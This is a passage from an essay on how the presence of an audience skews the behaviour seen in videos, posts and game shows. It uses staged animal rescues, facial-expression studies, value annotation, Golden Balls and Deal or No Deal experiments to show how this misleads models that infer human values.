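A learner that assumes ordinary planning makes the same inference as the simulated viewer. Suppose it watches a fake rescue and starts with even odds on whether the rescuer wants the kitten safe or doesn't care. The rescuer climbs into the pit, wraps the kitten in a towel and takes it to a vet. If each action is nine times as likely from somebody who cares, the odds in favour of caring rise to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1.

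But someone who wants views would also do all three things. As with the filmed pan, the learner assigns a high probability to its conclusion because its model omits the audience.

Inverse planning also usually takes the starting situation as given, so it misses the most revealing action in a fake rescue, which is that the creator put the kitten in the pit before recording. Chandra and colleagues use "flashbacks" to show how much the starting situation can matter. They fixed a single action, the robot pushing the cheese east, and had a program search for an earlier scene that would make it look helpful. The program found one in which a table blocks the short route, so the push sends the cheese the long way round to its tile. When they searched for a scene that would make the same push look like hindrance, the program found one in which the cheese is heading straight for its tile when the robot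 pushes it away.

Where a clip ends also affects what viewers infer. In one of the paper's plot twists, the robot pushes the cheese to pink and then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall. A viewer who saw only the first half would be confident that the robot was helping. Creators of fake rescue videos decide when the videos stop, and SMACC notes that very little is known about what happens to the animals afterward.

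So the learner tends to be most confident about behaviour that somebody designed to convince it. Creators can find such behaviour without knowing the mathematics. They can post many videos, see which ones get views and donations, and make more of those, which is a slow version of the program's search.

Dataset builders can add to the problem by preferring clips with a clear goal. Suppose a collection contains ten honestly helpful robots for every staged one, and a builder keeps only the clips that a viewer labels "helping". At the study's rates of 6% for honest clips and 73% for staged ones, 0.6 honest clips survive for every 0.73 staged ones, so about 55% of the surviving clips are staged. Real videos won't have these rates, and a real rescue can be clear, but a filter for clarity will favour staging wherever honest help is hard to recognise.

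### Do staged scenes still show what helping looks like?

One reply is that a model can still learn from a fake rescue. The scene works because viewers think helping an animal means getting it out of danger, and they want that to happen. On this view, the creator's motives hardly matter, since the video is good evidence of people's shared idea of helping.

I think this is partly right about the concept. In the kitchen study, the optimized animations illustrated "helping" much better than animations of robots that really were helpful. A model that only needed to label scenes as helping or hindering might benefit from training on them. The popularity of rescue videos is also some evidence that viewers care about animals.

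Fake rescues are poor practical examples because they show bad ways of helping, such as leaving an animal to struggle for minutes before doing anything. Veterinarians who reviewed the videos for SMACC pointed to a syringe that looked too large for a puppy, and warned that animals "saved" from predators may already have serious internal injuries. A robot that imitated these rescuers would wait too long and then handle the animal badly.

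Viewers don't reliably catch such mistakes. In a survey by Stumpf, Herbrandt and colleagues (2024), *Societal Perception of Animal Videos on Social Media*, only 45.8% of participants often noticed animal suffering in videos. In *Animals on Social Media* (2026), an RSPCA Australia podcast episode, SMACC's coordinator Nicola O'Brien explains that what looks like a smile on a macaque is a sign of fear. A staged scene only has to match the viewer's idea of helping, so it can contain the same mistakes as that idea.

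Staged scenes also provide little evidence of how much people care. To weight a kitten's safety in a reward function, we need to know how much time, money or discomfort somebody would give up to help it when nobody was watching. The creator of a fake rescue gets views for climbing into the pit, so the climb doesn't reveal how much they would give up for the kitten alone.

### Telling staged video from unstaged

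SMACC offers viewers a checklist covering the source (is there a genuine organisation, and does anybody follow up on the animal?), the plausibility of the event (would somebody really have come across this with a camera?) and the filming (does the rescuer delay, or are there several camera angles?). The three most common signs among the fakes were having no link to a genuine animal organisation (100%), showing a supposedly chance encounter that was unlikely to be one (88.9%), and coming from an account with several similar videos (80.8%).

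These percentages don't measure how well the signs work, because they describe only the fakes. Suppose that 5% of rescue videos are staged, and a clip shows an implausible chance encounter. If 10% of genuine rescue videos show the same sign, the probability that the clip is staged rises to about 32%. If half of them do, it rises only to about 9%. Genuine charities also post many similar rescues, so repeated posts may produce many false alarms. The percentages are also partly circular, because the coalition had to use some such signs to find the fakes.

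The checklist is for human viewers, and a model trained on short clips would often lack the information needed to use it. A clip separated from its account doesn't show who posted it, what else they posted or what became of the animal. Today Tonight exposed Gee's video by tracing the actors, and studying the footage could not have replaced that. Dataset builders could keep more of this context. O'Brien says that SMACC has compared fur patterns and suspects that some accounts reuse the same dog, and software could presumably run the same comparison across a whole dataset.

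A delay before the rescue is one sign of staging that remains visible in a clip. Filming a kitten struggling before helping it makes sense for someone who wants views, but much less for someone who wants it out of danger. A learner that included both motives could use the delay to distinguish them. But creators can respond by cutting the delay, and O'Brien says they are getting better at looking authentic. The believability terms in Chandra and colleagues' program similarly remove oddities that would reveal that a scene was scripted.

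AI-generated rescues are a separate problem. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) found that many recent viral videos of people saving dogs from train tracks were AI-generated, and O'Brien describes videos that seem to combine AI with footage of a staged rescue. A detector for synthetic images might catch the generated dogs, but it would not flag the video of the kitten in the pit, because the kitten, the snake and the rescuer were all real.

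## Emotions and values that models read from public videos

People may direct their expressions at whoever is watching, even in unstaged videos. Someone who unwraps a present on camera might like it, but they are also smiling for the person who gave it. Researchers have nonetheless used public videos to infer what people feel and value. Information about either would help a model that learns rewards. Russell's coffee robot, for example, relies on its owner seeming happy after drinking the coffee.

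### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) worked with researchers at Google to study whether people around the world make similar faces in similar situations. English-speaking raters in India first made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long (Scientific American, *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*). The team used these ratings to train a neural network to label facial movements with 16 emotion-related words, such as pain, doubt and triumph.

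A second network then sorted three million videos from 144 countries by visual content into 653 contexts, including weddings, weight lifting and fireworks. The researchers compared how often each expression appeared in each context across 12 world regions.

The second network might have chosen contexts partly from people's faces, which alone would create a link between faces and contexts. So the team took another three million videos and had a network assign contexts using only the words in the videos' labels and descriptions. The results were similar, though slightly less consistent.

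Each expression was associated with its own set of contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across the regions. The network tended to detect "amusement" with practical jokes and "triumph" with sport, wherever the video came from. In a university press release by Anwar, Dacher Keltner says the finding supports Darwin's theory that facial expressions of emotion are universal. Anwar also writes that people from different cultures share about 70% of the expressions they use in response to different situations. This claim is looser than the finding, because the 70% describes how well the links between labels and contexts carry over from one region to another.

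Alan Cowen, the first author, was more cautious, telling Scientific American that the team doesn't know what somebody is feeling from their facial movements and doesn't claim to infer it. In prank videos, a clip of an actor paid to laugh also pairs "amusement" with the context "practical joke", and thousands of such clips would strengthen that association even if none of the actors found the joke funny.

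### What the labels measured

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that facial movements carry emotional meanings of their own, and argues that the meaning of a face depends on everything around it. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) begins with a photograph in which Serena Williams seems to be screaming in terror, though she has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

Her first objection to the video study is that raters could see the scene around each boxed face. A rater could reasonably label an open mouth "triumph" in a stadium and "fear" in a burning house. So the network could find a real link between a certain facial expression and stadiums, even though raters chose "triumph" because of the stadium.

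The raters had also looked for YouTube videos that were likely to contain emotional expressions, which made the sample less likely to include people who feel something but don't show it. The researchers later dropped some labels, for example because the network predicted them poorly or because they overlapped with others. Barrett adds that the internet is a curated version of reality and no substitute for faces in everyday life.

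Her most damaging point for a model meant to learn private objectives is that nobody could check the labels against what the people in the videos felt. The network learned what one group of raters believed about faces and applied those beliefs to millions of other people. It couldn't distinguish a scowl of anger from one caused by concentration or gas pain. More ratings would improve the estimate of what raters believe, but they wouldn't show what the people in the videos felt.

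There is also evidence that faces vary more than a short list of labels suggests. Srinivasan and Martinez, whose work Barrett cites, searched the web for emotion words in six languages and collected over 7 million images of faces. Only 35 facial configurations turned up in all six languages, and none of them matched the expressions that Darwin proposed. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied photographs of actors, whose job is to make emotions readable. The actors' faces still varied considerably between scenes with similar emotional meaning.

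This is consistent with the 70% figure, because a link between a facial expression and a context can be equally weak in every region and still be well preserved across them.

Later studies have dealt with some of these problems. Brooks, Kim, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate the faces in 4,659 images and to rate each expression, in their own language, for 48 emotions and mental states (*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, 2024). This avoids relying on raters from one country, but it still measures what faces mean to observers. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) comes closer to measuring feelings because it relates faces in 45,231 reaction videos from North America, Europe and Japan to emotional experience. But the people in those videos presumably knew they were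 being filmed.

### Smiles at the bowling alley and on the podium

Field researchers had studied how an audience affects facial expressions long before this. A bowling alley is a convenient place for such research because a bowler who gets a strike is facing the pins, and friends behind can't see the bowler's face until the bowler turns around a few seconds later.

In *Social and emotional messages of smiling* (1979), Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston of Cornell University reported four sets of observations. In one set, covering 1,793 balls, bowlers often smiled when they were looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second set of 166 balls, 4% of bowlers who got a strike or spare smiled while still facing the pins, and 42% smiled once they had turned round, according to All About Psychology's *The Psychology of Smiling*.

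Turning round therefore multiplies the odds of a smile by about 17. That adds 2.9 on the log-odds scale from the greasy pan example, while the camera added 2.

Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda (1995) observed Olympic gold medallists during the awards ceremony. The medallists smiled up to 76% of the time while receiving their medals or greeting the spectators, but only 10% of the time while waiting behind the podium and 3% while listening to the national anthem. Some of them later reported how happy they had felt at each stage of the ceremony, and the levels were similar throughout. An observer who used smiles to measure happiness would have concluded that the medallists were much less happy during the anthem.

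Both comparisons are imperfect. A smile takes a moment to form, so some bowlers may have been about to smile anyway when they turned. The medallists were still in front of a crowd during the anthem, when people are expected to look solemn, so their 3% is not how much they would have smiled in private. It shows that the same happy person can smile a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the social situation requires.

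*Why Bowlers Smile* compares smiling to the bared-teeth displays that other primates use to signal appeasement and affiliation. If a smile is partly such a signal, a model that learns from public video will have trouble inferring what people feel from their smiles, because such video presumably shows many people facing a camera or each other and few people facing neither.

Suppose a household robot is estimating whether its owner enjoys coffee. It has learned from footage of people in company that people who are enjoying themselves smile 42% of the time and people who aren't smile 10% of the time (the second figure is invented). The robot starts with even odds, then watches its owner eat breakfast alone ten times without smiling. Each breakfast multiplies the odds of enjoyment by 0.58 / 0.90, so after ten the robot's estimate that its owner enjoys coffee is about 1%.

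Now suppose the robot accounts for people smiling much less when they are alone, say 4% of the time if they are enjoying themselves and 1% if they aren't. The same ten breakfasts then leave the probability at 42%. This robot would probably keep making coffee until it had better evidence, while the first would stop.

### Expressions without an audience

On an older view, an expression is mainly an outward sign of a feeling, and company only strengthens or suppresses the expression. People do smile when they are alone, and a few of the bowlers smiled at the pins. Kraut and Johnston's observations of 3,726 faces at a hockey game also give this view some support, since fans smiled when something good happened to their team as well as when they were socially involved. Their observations of 663 pedestrians are evidence against it, because talking made people much more likely to smile and nice weather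 made only a slight difference.

The World Economic Forum's *This is what the Olympics tell us about human emotion* (2016) describes a study by David Matsumoto, a psychologist and former Olympic judo coach, that used photographs of 84 judo athletes from 35 countries at the 2004 Olympics. A photographer took eight frames per second as the athletes learned whether they had won or lost, a moment when they probably had little time to think about viewers. Matsumoto presents this work as an answer to critics, including Barrett, who questioned whether the expressions found in laboratories occur in real life.

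The photographs are good evidence that people make facial expressions without being asked. But the athletes had just fought an opponent in front of a crowd, so we can't tell from their faces what they would have done alone.

Fridlund (1991) goes further and argues that even the expressions people make alone can be social, because they may be interacting with someone in their mind. If so, the 4% of bowlers who smiled at the pins may have been thinking of the friends behind them. This is hard to rule out, since almost any solitary smile could be meant for an imagined person. A robot builder doesn't need to settle the question, because both sides accept that company affects how often people smile, and this is enough to mislead a model that ignores it.

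### Values in influencers' videos

Values are harder to recognize in video than smiles. Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Nothing*, tested whether AI models can identify values in TikTok videos aimed at children and teenagers. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts people's broad goals into 19 basic values. These include achievement, tradition, caring for one's group, and "face", meaning protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation.

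The researchers compiled a list of 91 influencers by asking young people which creators they followed and adding suggestions from three chatbots. They took ten videos from each influencer's page, including any pinned videos, for a total of 885. Influencers presumably pinned the videos they wanted visitors to see.

For each video and each value, two trained annotators decided whether the video endorsed the value, confronted it (by contradicting or hindering it) or did neither. A third person settled disagreements. This produced 2,933 labels, about 3.3 per video.

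The annotators' agreement was 0.77 on a measure called Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect. This sounds high, but most values are absent from most videos, and annotators can easily agree about absences. To see how much this matters, treat each decision as simply "present" or "absent". AC1 is then

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - 2p(1-p)}{1 - 2p(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of decisions marked "present", about 17% here. Two annotators who marked 17% of the values completely at random would agree 71% of the time and score about 0.60. A score of 0.77 corresponds to about 84% agreement. So the trained annotators did better than chance, but by less than the figure suggests.

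The models did worse, even with the best method, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro turned each video into a written script and then identified the values from the script. Its F-score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found, was 0.45, or 0.41 if every value counts equally. Identifying values directly from the video scored 0.40. The scripts sometimes left out important details. In one video, an influencer seemed to drive an invisible car through the air, and the script didn't mention that he was actually moving. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and current ones might do considerably better.

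Even if a model got a perfect score, we still wouldn't know what influencers value. In one video, a man who has never played tennis tries to return 50 serves from the professional Taylor Fritz and keeps missing. The annotators marked achievement as endorsed, because he is trying, and face as confronted, because he humiliates himself. Both labels reasonably describe the video, but the man may value face rather than reject it. Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues note that influencers often make their living online and work hard to maximize exposure. If viewers like him because he is funny, missing the serves helps him protect his public image.

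### Readers who see different values

The TikTok annotators worked as a team with shared guidelines. Ordinary readers agree much less, according to *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which used the same 19 values but studied posts on X (formerly Twitter) rather than videos.

*Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in detail. The researchers collected posts from the feeds of 281 American users, who had installed a browser extension for this purpose. After filtering the posts and adding examples of rarer values, they asked 1,079 other people to score 30 posts each, rating how strongly each value was present from 0 to 6. In total, these people rated 5,211 posts.

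Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.201. Everyone agreed that one post, "Not all disabilities are visible!", expressed concern for equality and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some readers took it as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from looking at people.

The low correlation exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Suppose two readers each see a faint trace of a different value. They agree that the other 17 values are absent, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If neither sees any values, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers have to leave the pair out.

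Even so, some of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. A model that learns from ambitious readers would therefore tend to find more ambition in the same posts.

The researchers responded by predicting each reader's ratings separately:

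| Source of the ratings | Average correlation with an individual reader |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| Average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| Personalized model | 0.334 |

The personalized model combines the trained GPT-4o's predictions with a reader's answers to 25 calibration questions. It predicts the values that reader will see in a post better than another reader does. But its predictions for the same post can change with the reader, while the person who wrote the post has only one set of values, so a higher score here doesn't bring us closer to knowing the writer's values.

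### Displayed, perceived and held values

A displayed value is one that a video or post promotes, according to shared coding rules. A perceived value is one that a particular viewer sees in it. A held value is one that the person on screen would make sacrifices for, and it is the closest of the three to a private objective. The man on the tennis court displays indifference to humiliation, and some viewers may perceive courage, but he may care a great deal about his image.

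| Study | Target | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen and Keltner | Perceived (emotions) | Raters in India, whose judgments a network extended to other videos |
| Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues | Displayed (values) | Trained annotators with common guidelines |
| Epstein and colleagues | Perceived (values) | 1,079 individual readers |

None of these studies measured the feelings or values of the people who made the videos or posts. *Value-Spectrum* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also applies Schwartz's theory to more than 50,000 short videos, but does so to measure the preferences of AI models that browse them.

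The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make, because Schwartz's theory comes with a questionnaire that researchers could ask the 91 influencers to fill in anonymously. If their answers matched the values in their videos, the videos would be a useful guide to the values people hold, at least for influencers. If the two differed in a consistent way, for example because videos overstated excitement and understated security, a learner could try to correct for it. The influencers might still adjust their answers for the researcher, but they would have less to gain from doing so than they do in a video.

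### Learning values from advertisements

Another approach is to study viewers, who are usually not performing, instead of the people on screen. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proposes training language models on what people do rather than on annotators' judgments. Its introduction describes this behaviour as likes, shares and comments. Many of these acts are public, though, and people who comment on a post know that others can read the comment and may write it for that reason.

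Their data come instead from Meta's library of advertisements and show how the delivery of each of about 1.5 million ads was split between age groups, genders and US states. These signals aren't public acts, and somebody who scrolls past an ad for Adobe Illustrator has little reason to think anyone will judge them for it. But they may not have made a choice either, because Meta and the advertiser decide who gets the ad.

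Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that how often an ad is delivered to a group depends on the group's size, its interests and the advertiser's targeting. They use census figures to correct for size and treat the rest as a sign of interest, but the rest still includes targeting. If an advertiser sends an ad about renewable energy mainly to young Californians because it assumes they care about the climate, the data will make them look interested whether they are or not.

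The signals contain information about opinions. Pairs of regions that received similar ads also gave similar answers in Pew's opinion surveys (a correlation of 0.87), as did pairs of age and gender groups (0.65). Training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the ads also raised its match with US public opinion from 81.2 to 85.8 on a benchmark of 14,554 survey questions. But advertisers who knew their customers well could produce the same correlations even if the customers ignored every ad.

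These results also concern groups, so they don't show what any particular viewer values. Respondents to the surveys used as the benchmark also know they are being observed, since a researcher will record their answers.

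## A television game show and a model of concern for reputation

Some people on video seem to make sacrifices for a value. On the British game show *Golden Balls*, players could give up thousands of pounds to treat a stranger fairly. They had to decide on television, so a player who shared might have cared about being fair or about looking fair.

The show ran on ITV from 2007 to 2009. Four contestants built up a jackpot and voted off two of the group. After a brief talk in which they could promise to share, the two finalists each secretly chose a ball marked "split" or "steal".

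| Player's choice | Other player splits | Other player steals |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Half the jackpot | Nothing |
| Steal | The whole jackpot | Nothing |

If the other player splits, stealing pays twice as much as splitting. If the other player steals, both choices pay nothing. Stealing therefore never pays less, and a player who cares only about money should steal. (This is a "weak" form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard puzzle about cooperation. In the usual form, stealing would pay strictly more in both cases.)

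Van Dolder (2014), in *Game Shows, Gambles, and Economic Behavior*, reports that 52.8% of 574 real finalists split. The jackpots averaged £13,416, with a median of £4,300. A player who thought the other was equally likely to split or steal gave up an expected £1,075 by splitting the median jackpot. In one episode, a trainee accountant stole a £100,150 jackpot from a collection agent.

### Being fair and looking fair

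Being on television could push players toward splitting or stealing. They might not want to look like a "jerk" in front of the country, as van Dolder notes, but they might not want to look like a "sucker" either. Players who expect the other person to steal have an extra reason to split, because splitting then costs them nothing and makes them look nice.

Players split less often as jackpots grew, until the rate levelled off at around 45% for medium and large ones. Van Dolder suggests that a few hundred pounds seemed so little on this show that players thought they might as well cooperate in public. But players who sincerely wanted to be fair, though not at any price, would also split more often when it meant giving up less money.

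*Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) reports that 50% of 286 players split, and compares this with an earlier experiment in which 53% of 138 people cooperated in a single game with the same structure. The similar rates could mean that television makes no difference, or that the audience made players kinder and the large jackpots made them greedier by about the same amount.

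Burton-Chellew and West also used interviews that players gave before the game, out of the other contestants' hearing. Of the 148 players who stated a clear plan, 68 said they would split and 80 said they would steal. Later, 21 of the intended splitters stole and 23 of the intended stealers split, so 70 split in the end. The small change in the total might mean that facing an opponent has little overall effect. It doesn't show how players would behave in private, because the interviews seem to have been part of the programme. If so, 80 people were willing to tell viewers that they planned to steal. Burton-Chellew and West suggest that players may feel they can tell their friends that a game show doesn't reflect how they treat people in real life.

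### The game without viewers

In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain how people predict what a player will feel when the result comes out. To do this, they modelled how observers infer a player's motives from the player's choice.

They began with an imaginary anonymous version of the game. In simplified form, a player's utility from an outcome is

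$$U_{\text{anonymous}} = w_M \times \text{money} - w_A \times \text{ahead} - w_D \times \text{behind}$$

"Ahead" is how much more the player gets than the opponent, and "behind" is how much less. The weights are between 0 and 1 and describe the player's private preferences. Someone with a high w_M wants money, someone with a high w_A dislikes taking more than the other person, and someone with a high w_D dislikes ending up with less. The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed these two kinds of inequality aversion to explain why people in experiments often don't just maximize their winnings.

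Players don't know what the opponent will do, so they average this utility over the opponent's two possible choices, according to how likely they think each one is. They then choose by the softmax rule. (The full model also uses something like a logarithm, so that an extra £1,000 matters less when the amounts are already large, and it counts winnings relative to what the player had expected to win.)

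### Adding the viewers

In the public version, players also care what people will conclude about their private preferences:

$$U_{\text{public}}(a) = U_{\text{anonymous}}(a) + \text{pot} \times \left[ -r_M\,\hat{w}_M(a) + r_A\,\hat{w}_A(a) + r_D\,\hat{w}_D(a) \right]$$

Here a is the choice to split or steal, and U_anonymous(a) is the average just described. Each ŵ(a) is the weight the player expects viewers to infer from that choice. The r weights measure how much the player cares about each of these inferences. The part in brackets, multiplied by the pot, is the player's reputation utility.

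The signs reflect the assumption that players want to seem uninterested in money, unwilling to take more than their share, and unwilling to let others take advantage of them. Concern for reputation can therefore favour splitting, to avoid looking like a jerk, or stealing, to avoid looking like a sucker. Houlihan and colleagues also assume that a choice reveals more about a player when more money is at stake, so the formula multiplies by the pot.

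To calculate this utility, the player has to imagine viewers seeing each possible choice and inferring which private preferences would have made it sensible. The player judges how good or bad those inferences would be, adds this to the value of the money and the fairness of the outcome, and then chooses. An observer who wants to know the player's motives has to work backward from the choice through all of these steps, including the player's guess about what observers would think.

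A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the pot is worth 4 units and a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to split or steal. The example omits the logarithms and the dislike of being behind, and sets w_M and the temperature to 1. Splitting is then worth 1 on average, because the player gets 2 units if the opponent also splits and nothing if the opponent steals.

Stealing is worth 2 to a selfish player (w_A = 0) and 0 to a fair player (w_A = 1), for whom the discomfort of taking everything cancels out the pleasure of the money. In the anonymous game, the fair player therefore splits 73% of the time and the selfish player 27%.

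The next step adds viewers who begin with even odds on whether the player is fair or selfish, and who take the choice at face value. If the player splits, the viewers think there is a 73% chance that the player is fair, so the w_A they infer is 0.73 on average. If the player steals, the average is 0.27. For a selfish player with r_A = 1, the better reputation from splitting is worth 4 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 1.85. This is more than the 1 unit the player loses by splitting, so the player now splits 70% of the time.

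| Player | Splits on television | Splits anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, doesn't care about reputation | 73% | 73% |
| Selfish, cares about reputation | 70% | 27% |
| Selfish, doesn't care about reputation | 27% | 27% |

Suppose a learner considers these three players equally likely and then sees one of them split. The probability that the player is fair rises to 43%, and the probability that the player is selfish but cares about reputation rises to 41%. A learner that considered only the fair player and the unconcerned selfish one would be 73% sure that the player was fair. Ten televised splits in a row, each in front of new viewers, would practically rule out the unconcerned selfish player, but the odds between the other two would be only about 3 to 2 in favor of the fair player.

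As with the filmed pan, we could tell the two apart by seeing what they do when nobody is watching. Nobody has run *Golden Balls* in private for jackpots like these, although field experiments on fundraising have let people avoid their audience.

The result also depends on how suspicious the viewers are. If viewers know that some players split for show, a split impresses them less, and the selfish player gains less from it. When viewers consider all three kinds of player equally likely and the player expects this, the selfish player who cares about reputation splits about 54% of the time instead of 70%. So a learner needs to know what players thought viewers would believe, which may differ from what viewers actually believed.

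### What observers inferred, and whether they were right

Houlihan and colleagues showed online participants invented scenarios in which a player split or stole, and asked them to judge the player's motives. Participants thought players who split cared less about money than players who stole, and more about not taking an unfair share. They also thought players who split cared more about being seen as having these motives, and that players who stole cared more about looking like strong competitors.

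A single split therefore raised participants' estimates of both fairness and concern for looking fair, as it did in the example. The model's inferences were very similar.

In a larger test, 1,512 people predicted how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions, such as guilt, envy and relief. The model's predictions had an agreement of 0.854 with theirs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement fell to 0.762 in a version that didn't use the player's choice to infer motives, and to 0.663 in one that assumed players cared only about money. The money-only version leaves out both fairness and reputation, so the drop doesn't show how much the reputation terms contributed.

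In this test, participants also saw a photograph of the player and a short description, such as "software engineer at Google" or a city councilman about to run for the State Senate. Other participants, who had judged the same players' motives, thought the engineer cared more than the councilman about not ending up worse off than the opponent, even when both had split. One choice can't show which motive a player had, so people had to rely on what they already believed, and a face and a job title could change those beliefs.

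None of this shows that the inferences were correct. Houlihan and colleagues say they tested only whether the model and the observers agreed, not whether either was right about the players.

Participants and the model both inferred that people who split usually expect their opponent to split too. This can be loosely compared with the real show, where van Dolder found little sign that players adjusted their choices to anything that predicted their opponent's choice. For example, players who promised to split were 31 percentage points more likely to do so, but their opponents didn't respond to the promise. Players might still have acted on expectations about their opponents, but if so, those expectations weren't very accurate.

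Newer work has the same gap. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that people's guesses about how much someone wanted a food depended on how close that person was to their companion. This is more evidence that observers take the social setting into account, but it doesn't show that they do so accurately. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) lists inferring people's concern for their image as a direction for future research.

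### Playing in front of a crowd

In *Risky Choice in the Limelight*, Baltussen, van den Assem and van Dolder (2016) had people play another television game, *Deal or No Deal*, with and without an audience. The game measures willingness to take risks rather than fairness. The figures below come from the version of the paper in van Dolder's thesis.

Each player picks one of 26 closed cases containing different prizes, then opens the others over up to nine rounds. After each round, a "banker" offers to buy the player's own case. Accepting ends the game. A player who refuses must open more cases and may get a worse offer. The prizes were real money, from one cent to €500, with an average of €39.14.

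In the first experiment, 40 students in Rotterdam played on private computers in a quiet laboratory. Another 40 played on a lit stage in a lecture theatre, with video cameras, a popular lecturer as host, and an audience that could applaud and shout advice. Both groups played the same 40 games, with prizes and offers appearing in the same order.

The second experiment had 91 students in the laboratory and 40 on stage. This time the researchers told players exactly how the banker calculated the offers. They also added a group of 51 students who watched from the audience and later played in the laboratory, to check whether people on stage behaved differently because they had seen others play.

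| Measure | First: laboratory | First: stage | Second: laboratory | Second: stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average round in which players stopped | 7.93 | 6.93 | 7.87 | 7.55 |
| Estimated value of a 50% chance of €100 | €69 | €28 | €63 | €38 |
| Loss aversion | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Loss aversion, which is how much more a loss matters to someone than an equal gain, was higher on stage in both experiments. The difference in stopping rounds was statistically significant only in the first. But players in the second experiment faced different random games, and once the researchers allowed for each player's offers and risks, those on stage were significantly more likely to take the deal. They were also more cautious than the students who had watched others before playing, so watching others doesn't explain the result.

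The second row of the table resembles the change of sign in the pan example. A 50% chance of €100 is worth €50 on average, so people who valued it at €69 in the laboratory were seeking risk, while those who valued it at €28 on stage were avoiding it. A model trained on the stage choices would predict that people would accept €40 instead of the gamble, but in the laboratory they would have refused.

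However, these values come from a standard expected-utility model, which explained the choices less well than a model based on prospect theory. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If that point is the gamble's average of €50, then under the prospect-theory estimates for the first experiment, the gamble is worth about €48 to players in the laboratory and €40 on stage. Players were still more cautious on stage, but the effect is much smaller than in the expected-utility model. The estimated size of an audience effect can therefore depend a great deal on the learner's model of choice.

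Baltussen and colleagues found that players reacted to luck in much the same way on stage and in the laboratory, taking more risks after the game had gone much worse or much better than expected. On stage in the first experiment, unlucky players accepted 2% of offers, lucky players 16%, and those in between 19%. The laboratory figures were 6%, 11% and 13%. A learner given only the stage games could correctly infer that people who have had bad luck tend to keep gambling, but would overestimate how cautious people are in general.

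Players might also take a deal because it lets them leave the stage. Van Dolder argues that this is unlikely to explain the results. Unlucky players had little money left to play for, so a wish to leave should have affected them most, but they were the ones who usually carried on.

The laboratory wasn't fully private either, since the researchers recorded every choice. The experiments therefore measure the added effect of a crowd, a host and cameras on people who are already taking part in a study.

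### One stranger who learns the choice

Grimm (2018), in *Show What You Risk*, tested a much smaller audience and found no overall effect. In Munich, 428 participants each received 100 Taler, an experimental currency, worth €5. They could invest any part of it in an asset that was equally likely to return 2.5 times the investment or nothing.

Each participant sat opposite a partner and saw the partner's photograph on the screen. Half knew the partner would learn how much they had invested, but only at the end of the experiment. The other half knew their choice would stay anonymous. Because everyone could see a partner, the comparison isolates the effect of the partner learning the choice.

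Participants whose partner would learn their choice invested 51.14 Taler on average, and the others invested 52.29. The first group reported feeling more watched. Women with a male partner invested 8.4 Taler less when he would learn their choice, but Grimm thinks this probably reflects chance differences between the groups.

Grimm's study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 7 Taler, or 0.27 standard deviations. In the first stage experiment, the difference in stopping rounds was about half a standard deviation, judging from its p-value, and in the second it was about a seventh of one. Grimm would probably have detected an effect as large as the first, but could easily have missed one as small as the second.

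Besides size, the audiences differed in several ways:

| | Stage experiments | Grimm |
|---|---|---|
| Who watched | A crowd, a host and cameras | One other participant |
| When they learned the choice | Immediately | At the end |
| What they learned | Offers, choices and results | The amount invested |
| Could they respond during the game? | Yes, with applause and advice | No |
| Money at stake | Up to €500 | €5, or €12.50 if the participant invested everything and won |

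Grimm chose this design to remove other influences, such as the pressure of a live audience or a chance to explain the choice. That left the opportunity to signal one's taste for risk, which is close to what reputation utility means.

Such a signal has little effect if people don't know what would impress the observer. Participants thought others would consider it appropriate to invest about 50 Taler if they were men and 43 if they were women, so neither extreme caution nor great daring was clearly admirable. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* found that people respond when they know the observer's taste. Its participants learned how two partners gambled, then made choices that one of them would observe. They gambled less when the cautious partner was observing and slightly more when the daring one was, although this increase was only marginally significant. If people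 in Grimm's study made different guesses about what their partners liked, some may have invested more and others less, which would leave the average unchanged.

But another of Grimm's results counts against this explanation. Participants also said how risk-loving they wanted to seem. Those who wanted to seem more risk-loving should have invested more when their partner would learn the choice, and those who wanted to seem cautious should have invested less. Grimm found no significant sign of this, even among people who said they cared a lot about how others saw them.

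### Reputation or nerves

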